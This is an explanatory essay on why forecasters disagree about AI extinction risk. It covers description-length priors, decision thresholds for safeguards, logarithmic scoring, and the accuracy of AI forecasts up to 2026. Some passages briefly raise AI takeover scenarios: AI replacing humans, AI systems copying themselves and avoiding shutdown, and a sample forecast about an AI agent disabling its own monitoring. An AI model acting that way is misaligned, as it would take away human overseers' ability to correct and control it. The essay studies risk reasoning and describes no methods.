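A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 per cent means odds of about 1 to 832. The concerned group's odds are therefore about 208 times the sceptics'. Since 208 is roughly 2^7.7, the two groups differ by about 7.7 bits, which is a small difference in description length, less than the eight bits used to store one ASCII character. An interpreter for even a tiny language such as Brainfuck takes hundreds of bits, so changing the reference machine could close this gap or make it many times wider.

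### Why eight weeks of debate changed so little

The institute doubts that the groups simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points.

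The groups differed more about the long run. The median concerned participant said AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

These differences rested on more general ones. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated in real systems.

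This last difference matters for Anna because a case for takeover based on description length has many steps, from the choice of a machine to the link between short programs and trained networks. The sceptics would probably have given it little weight even if everyone had agreed on the machine. One reader of the study suggested that the concerned group may rely on theory because they are predicting a break with precedent and have little historical evidence to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever people's reasons for making them.

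### A threshold of 1 per cent

People can disagree about a probability without disagreeing about what to do. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the probability of the disaster is p, the safeguard saves p × $100 billion on average, so it is worth buying if p is above 1 per cent. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2 per cent.

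The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is 3.1 bits below the 1 per cent threshold, and the concerned group's 20 per cent is 4.6 bits above it, so they would disagree about this safeguard. But both groups would buy a safeguard with a threshold of 0.01 per cent, and neither would buy one with a threshold of 50 per cent. Their 7.7 bits of disagreement affect a decision only if its threshold lies between their estimates.

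Suppose someone estimates the risk at exactly 1 per cent, but the choice of reference machine could multiply or divide the odds by some power of 2.

| Uncertainty about the machine | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 bits | 0.13% | 7.5% |
| 5 bits | 0.03% | 24% |
| 10 bits | 0.001% | 91% |
| 20 bits | 0.000001% | 99.99% |

The ten-bit row starts with odds of 1 to 99, or 1 per cent. Multiplying them by 1,024 gives about 10.3 to 1, or 91 per cent. Dividing them by 1,024 gives about 1 to 101,000, or 0.001 per cent. Ten bits is a very small difference between two programming languages, but it is enough to turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one.

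### The test across machines

A description-length argument should change a decision only if the estimated risk falls on the same side of the decision threshold under every reference machine the parties accept. The argument must also move at least one party's estimate across that threshold, because otherwise they would all have made the same choices without it.

Suppose Ben starts with the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent, and Anna gives him an argument that shifts the odds by different amounts on different machines.

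| Shift in the odds of disaster on the machines they accept | Ben's new estimate | Is the safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 5 to 40 bits | 3.7% to nearly 100% | Yes, on every machine |
| Up by 1 to 40 bits | 0.24% to nearly 100% | Depends on the machine |
| Between 40 bits down and 2 bits up | Nearly 0 to 0.5% | No, on every machine |

With the shifts in the top row, Ben should buy the safeguard, although he and Anna haven't agreed on a machine and don't know the risk to within a factor of 20. The argument only has to move him by at least 3.1 bits on every accepted machine. With the shifts in the middle row, the argument gives him no reason to change his mind, even though it might be overwhelming on most of those machines.

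The invariance theorem can't establish that Anna and Ben are in the top row. It can allow shifts of more than a thousand bits even between two small languages, so Anna and Ben would have to work out the result separately in each language they accept. Even then, someone might later find a shorter program for Ben's theory in one of those languages and undo their agreement.

Some people would reject this test and average the risk over the machines instead. If the risk is 91 per cent under one machine and 0.001 per cent under another, equal weights give an average of about 46 per cent, which clearly justifies buying the safeguard. A weight of only about 1.1 per cent on the high figure is enough to bring the average above the threshold.

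Unlike the test, averaging over machines gives an answer in every case, but Anna and Ben would have to choose the weights, which is as hard as choosing a machine. They also couldn't adopt a rule of buying a safeguard whenever some machine makes the risk look high, because someone can build a machine that makes any danger they can describe probable, including the danger that the safeguard itself will do harm. If the accepted machines disagree, the decision has to rest on other evidence.

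A range can reflect the evidence better than an average. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. Belief is the degree to which the evidence supports an outcome, and plausibility is 1 minus the degree to which it supports the opposite. If the evidence supports a disaster to degree 0.03 and its absence to degree 0.6, the range runs from 3 to 40 per cent, and the safeguard is worth buying at either end. If the support for a disaster were only 0.002, the range would include the threshold above which the safeguard is worth buying, and policymakers would know that they needed more evidence.

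### A rough shared language

Defenders of description length can reply that scientists routinely compare the simplicity of theories without worrying about reference machines. Astronomers, for example, don't choose a programming language before calling an ellipse simple. They can add that people with similar educations share a language that is good enough for these comparisons, and that the contrived machines in the proofs never come up in practice.

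This reply is right when there is plenty of data. Statisticians often choose between models by the length of a description in two parts,

total length = length of the theory + log2(1/P),

where P is the probability that the theory gives to the data. Suppose an astronomer has 1,000 measurements of a planet's position. An elliptical orbit needs more numbers to describe than a circular one, which adds 40 bits in one language and 400 in another. If the ellipse saves two bits on each measurement, it saves 2,000 bits in all, and it wins comfortably in both languages. The extra length of a theory stays the same as measurements accumulate, while the saving grows.

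*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) explains a more recent example from machine learning, the work of Finzi and colleagues on epiplexity. Epiplexity is the length of the theory part when the programs must also run within a time limit. Finzi and colleagues estimate it from a network's training, using prequential coding. Before each new example, the current version of the network assigns probabilities to what it could be, and the example's code length is log2(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to what appears. The sum of these lengths is the code length of the network and the data together. Subtracting the data's code length under the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone.

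Finzi and colleagues also tried a different scheme, requential coding, which gave lengths between a half and a tenth as long, but the two sets of results were correlated. In one experiment, they trained networks on chess games in two formats, with the final board either after the moves or before them. The second format is harder to predict, because the network has to work backwards from a position to a game. It also gave a higher epiplexity, and the network trained on it did better on unfamiliar chess problems.

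Researchers can use description lengths productively even when two coding schemes give different numbers of bits. But these researchers were looking for a broad relationship, and they could check it by testing the networks on new problems. Two schemes' results can be correlated overall and still differ on a particular close comparison.

Anna and Ben are in a worse position than the astronomer because their theories give similar probabilities to everything that has happened so far. The data therefore take about the same number of bits to encode under either theory. Almost all the difference in total length comes from the length of the theories, which is the part that depends on the language. A rough shared language is enough if the result is far from the threshold in every variant of that language, and the test across machines makes this condition exact.

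### Forecasts as codes

Anna and Ben can avoid measuring the theory part if they both make forecasts before the events. Neither can then tailor a theory to the results, so they need to compare only the code lengths of what happened. As in prequential coding, an event to which a forecaster gave probability p has a code length of log2(1/p) bits. This number is the same in every programming language, so they don't need a reference machine.

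Forecasting websites already score forecasts by code length, under another name. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the logarithmic score of a forecast as the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Dividing this score by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and changing the sign gives a code length in bits, so a higher score means a shorter code.

The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. Metaculus compares it with a naive score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Forecasting the true probability, about 17 per cent, earns an average naive score of 0.72, but forecasting 5 per cent earns 0.80, so the naive score encourages exaggeration. The average code length, however, is shortest when the forecast is the true probability. It is about 0.65 bits for that forecast, 0.78 bits for 5 per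 cent and 0.72 bits for 30 per cent.

Suppose Anna and Ben each use their theory to answer five questions about the coming year.

| Question | Anna | Ben | Result | Anna's code | Ben's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems pass a certain hard programming test? | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Will a large company appoint an AI system to run a division? | 50% | 10% | No | 1.00 | 0.15 |
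| Will investigators confirm that an AI agent in ordinary use disabled its own monitoring? | 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Will unemployment rise by two percentage points? | 30% | 5% | No | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Will a certain AI licensing law pass? | 20% | 50% | No | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | | 2.90 | 4.87 |

Anna's total is about two bits shorter than Ben's. If we multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, Anna gets 0.134 and Ben gets 0.034, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Someone who thought the two theories equally credible before the year began should now give Anna's a probability of about 80 per cent, assuming one of them is true.

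This calculation treats the five questions as independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to follow a slow trend or a fast one. Each of ten benchmarks has a 10 per cent chance of being beaten this year on the slow trend and a 90 per cent chance on the fast one, so the forecast for each is 50 per cent. If all ten are beaten, adding the separate code lengths gives ten bits. But the forecaster expected the results to be correlated, because they all depend on the same trend, and gave a probability of about 17 per cent to all ten being beaten. Encoding that joint outcome takes only 2.5 bits.

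This score penalises overconfidence. Metaculus points out that someone who moves from 99 to 99.9 per cent gains almost nothing if they are right and loses heavily if they are wrong. In bits, the gain is 0.013 and the loss is 3.3. Metaculus therefore restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, so the penalty for a single mistake is at most about ten bits.

### The record of AI forecasts

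By late 2026 there were enough AI forecasts to check which kinds of forecaster did well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Readers who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

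Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

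The largest surprise was in mathematical research. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems with a prize of a million dollars each. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as these was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by December 2027. Encoding a success takes 3.8 bits with Todd's forecast and one bit with a forecast of 50 per cent. On this question alone, the evidence favours a model that gave 50 per cent over Todd's by a factor of about 7.

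But most of these misses probably have the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether AI would keep to the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between. Forecasters who did this would underestimate progress in mathematics and programming, and growth in revenue, all at once. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, which fits Ben's picture of gradual adoption.

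Forecasters have sometimes done well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. For OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the actual score was 72.6 per cent. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

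AI systems have become about as good at general forecasting as the best people. Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A team's points on a yes-or-no question are 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the two teams' probabilities, so 69 points equal one bit. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by an average of 14.8 points, or about a fifth of a bit, per yes-or-no question. According to Metaculus, their lead in spring 2026 averaged 2.51 points, or 0.036 bits, over 63 such questions. That adds up to about 2.3 bits, roughly the difference between Anna and Ben in the example.

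People's average lead over AI models across all question types fell from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, though the top four individual forecasters were still people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about the two groups using a different test.

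So Anna and Ben could ask a bot for its forecast, although its track record may not extend to their question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) regards AI progress as the field where methods that work elsewhere keep failing. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and an event with that probability takes 4.3 bits to encode. A possible example of the problem is Metaculus's advice to its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice helps with most questions about the next few months, but it amounts to Ben's prior, and it would have made forecasts about AI worse.

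### Outcomes without precedent

A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly impossible to score in time to use the result. If no catastrophe happens by then, encoding that outcome takes 0.32 bits under the concerned group's forecast of 20 per cent risk and 0.002 bits under the sceptics' forecast of 0.12 per cent, so the sceptics gain an advantage of about a third of a bit. If a catastrophe happens, possibly leaving nobody to score the forecasts, the concerned group gains an advantage of 7.4 bits.

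Short-term questions avoid the wait, but good scores on them may not predict good scores on long-term ones. Two priors can give the same predictions up to a certain date and opposite forecasts for 2100. Real forecasters have been in a similar position. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that superforecasters and experts made in 2022. The two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The earlier report on that tournament found that the groups disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity, and the scores gave no reason to trust either group more.

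The errors Todd describes are weaker evidence against the sceptics than they might seem, even though superforecasters underestimated AI by the most. In the 2023 study, progress in many AI capabilities didn't look like a strong crux, and both groups already expected very capable AI this century. Faster progress makes the sceptics' median date of 2450 for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world harder to defend, but it is weaker evidence about what goals AI systems will have, on which the groups also disagreed.

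A decision about a safeguard requires estimates of the risk with it and without it, which are even harder to make. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Even a good answer to such a question may not show the effect of a choice. If governments buy safeguards mostly when they see signs of danger, disasters could be more common after they buy one, even though the safeguard makes each disaster less likely. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing whether AI forecasters can distinguish the effect of a choice from this kind of correlation in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that, unlike the arrival of superhuman AI, they can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

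Warnings also change what they predict. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that the stronger the case for an existential risk, the more likely people are to act on it and avert the disaster. (This is the scientist Michael Nielsen, not the philosopher of the same name who helped prove the theorem on polarisation.) If someone in 1940 had proved that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. If the proof had stopped them, the forecast of a burning atmosphere would have scored badly against what happened, because it had convinced people to prevent the fire.

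Nielsen calls the "probability of doom" a misleading concept because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. This objection applies to a single figure for what will happen, while the safeguard calculation uses the risk if nobody acts. If a warning leads people to act, that risk is never tested. Anna could therefore be right to recommend the safeguard and still score worse than Ben for the rest of their lives.

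Anna and Ben can still look for evidence that would arrive before the catastrophe and change Ben's decision. One of the strongest cruxes in the 2023 study was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Suppose Ben puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, gives such a finding a 1 per cent chance, and would raise his estimate to 5 per cent if it came. To be consistent, he must lower his estimate to about 0.07 per cent if it doesn't come, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.07 ≈ 0.12.

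Like any consistent forecaster, Ben expects his estimate to stay the same on average. But the finding would raise it by about 5.5 bits, past the 1 per cent threshold. Anna would buy the safeguard today, and Ben can commit now to buying it if the finding comes.
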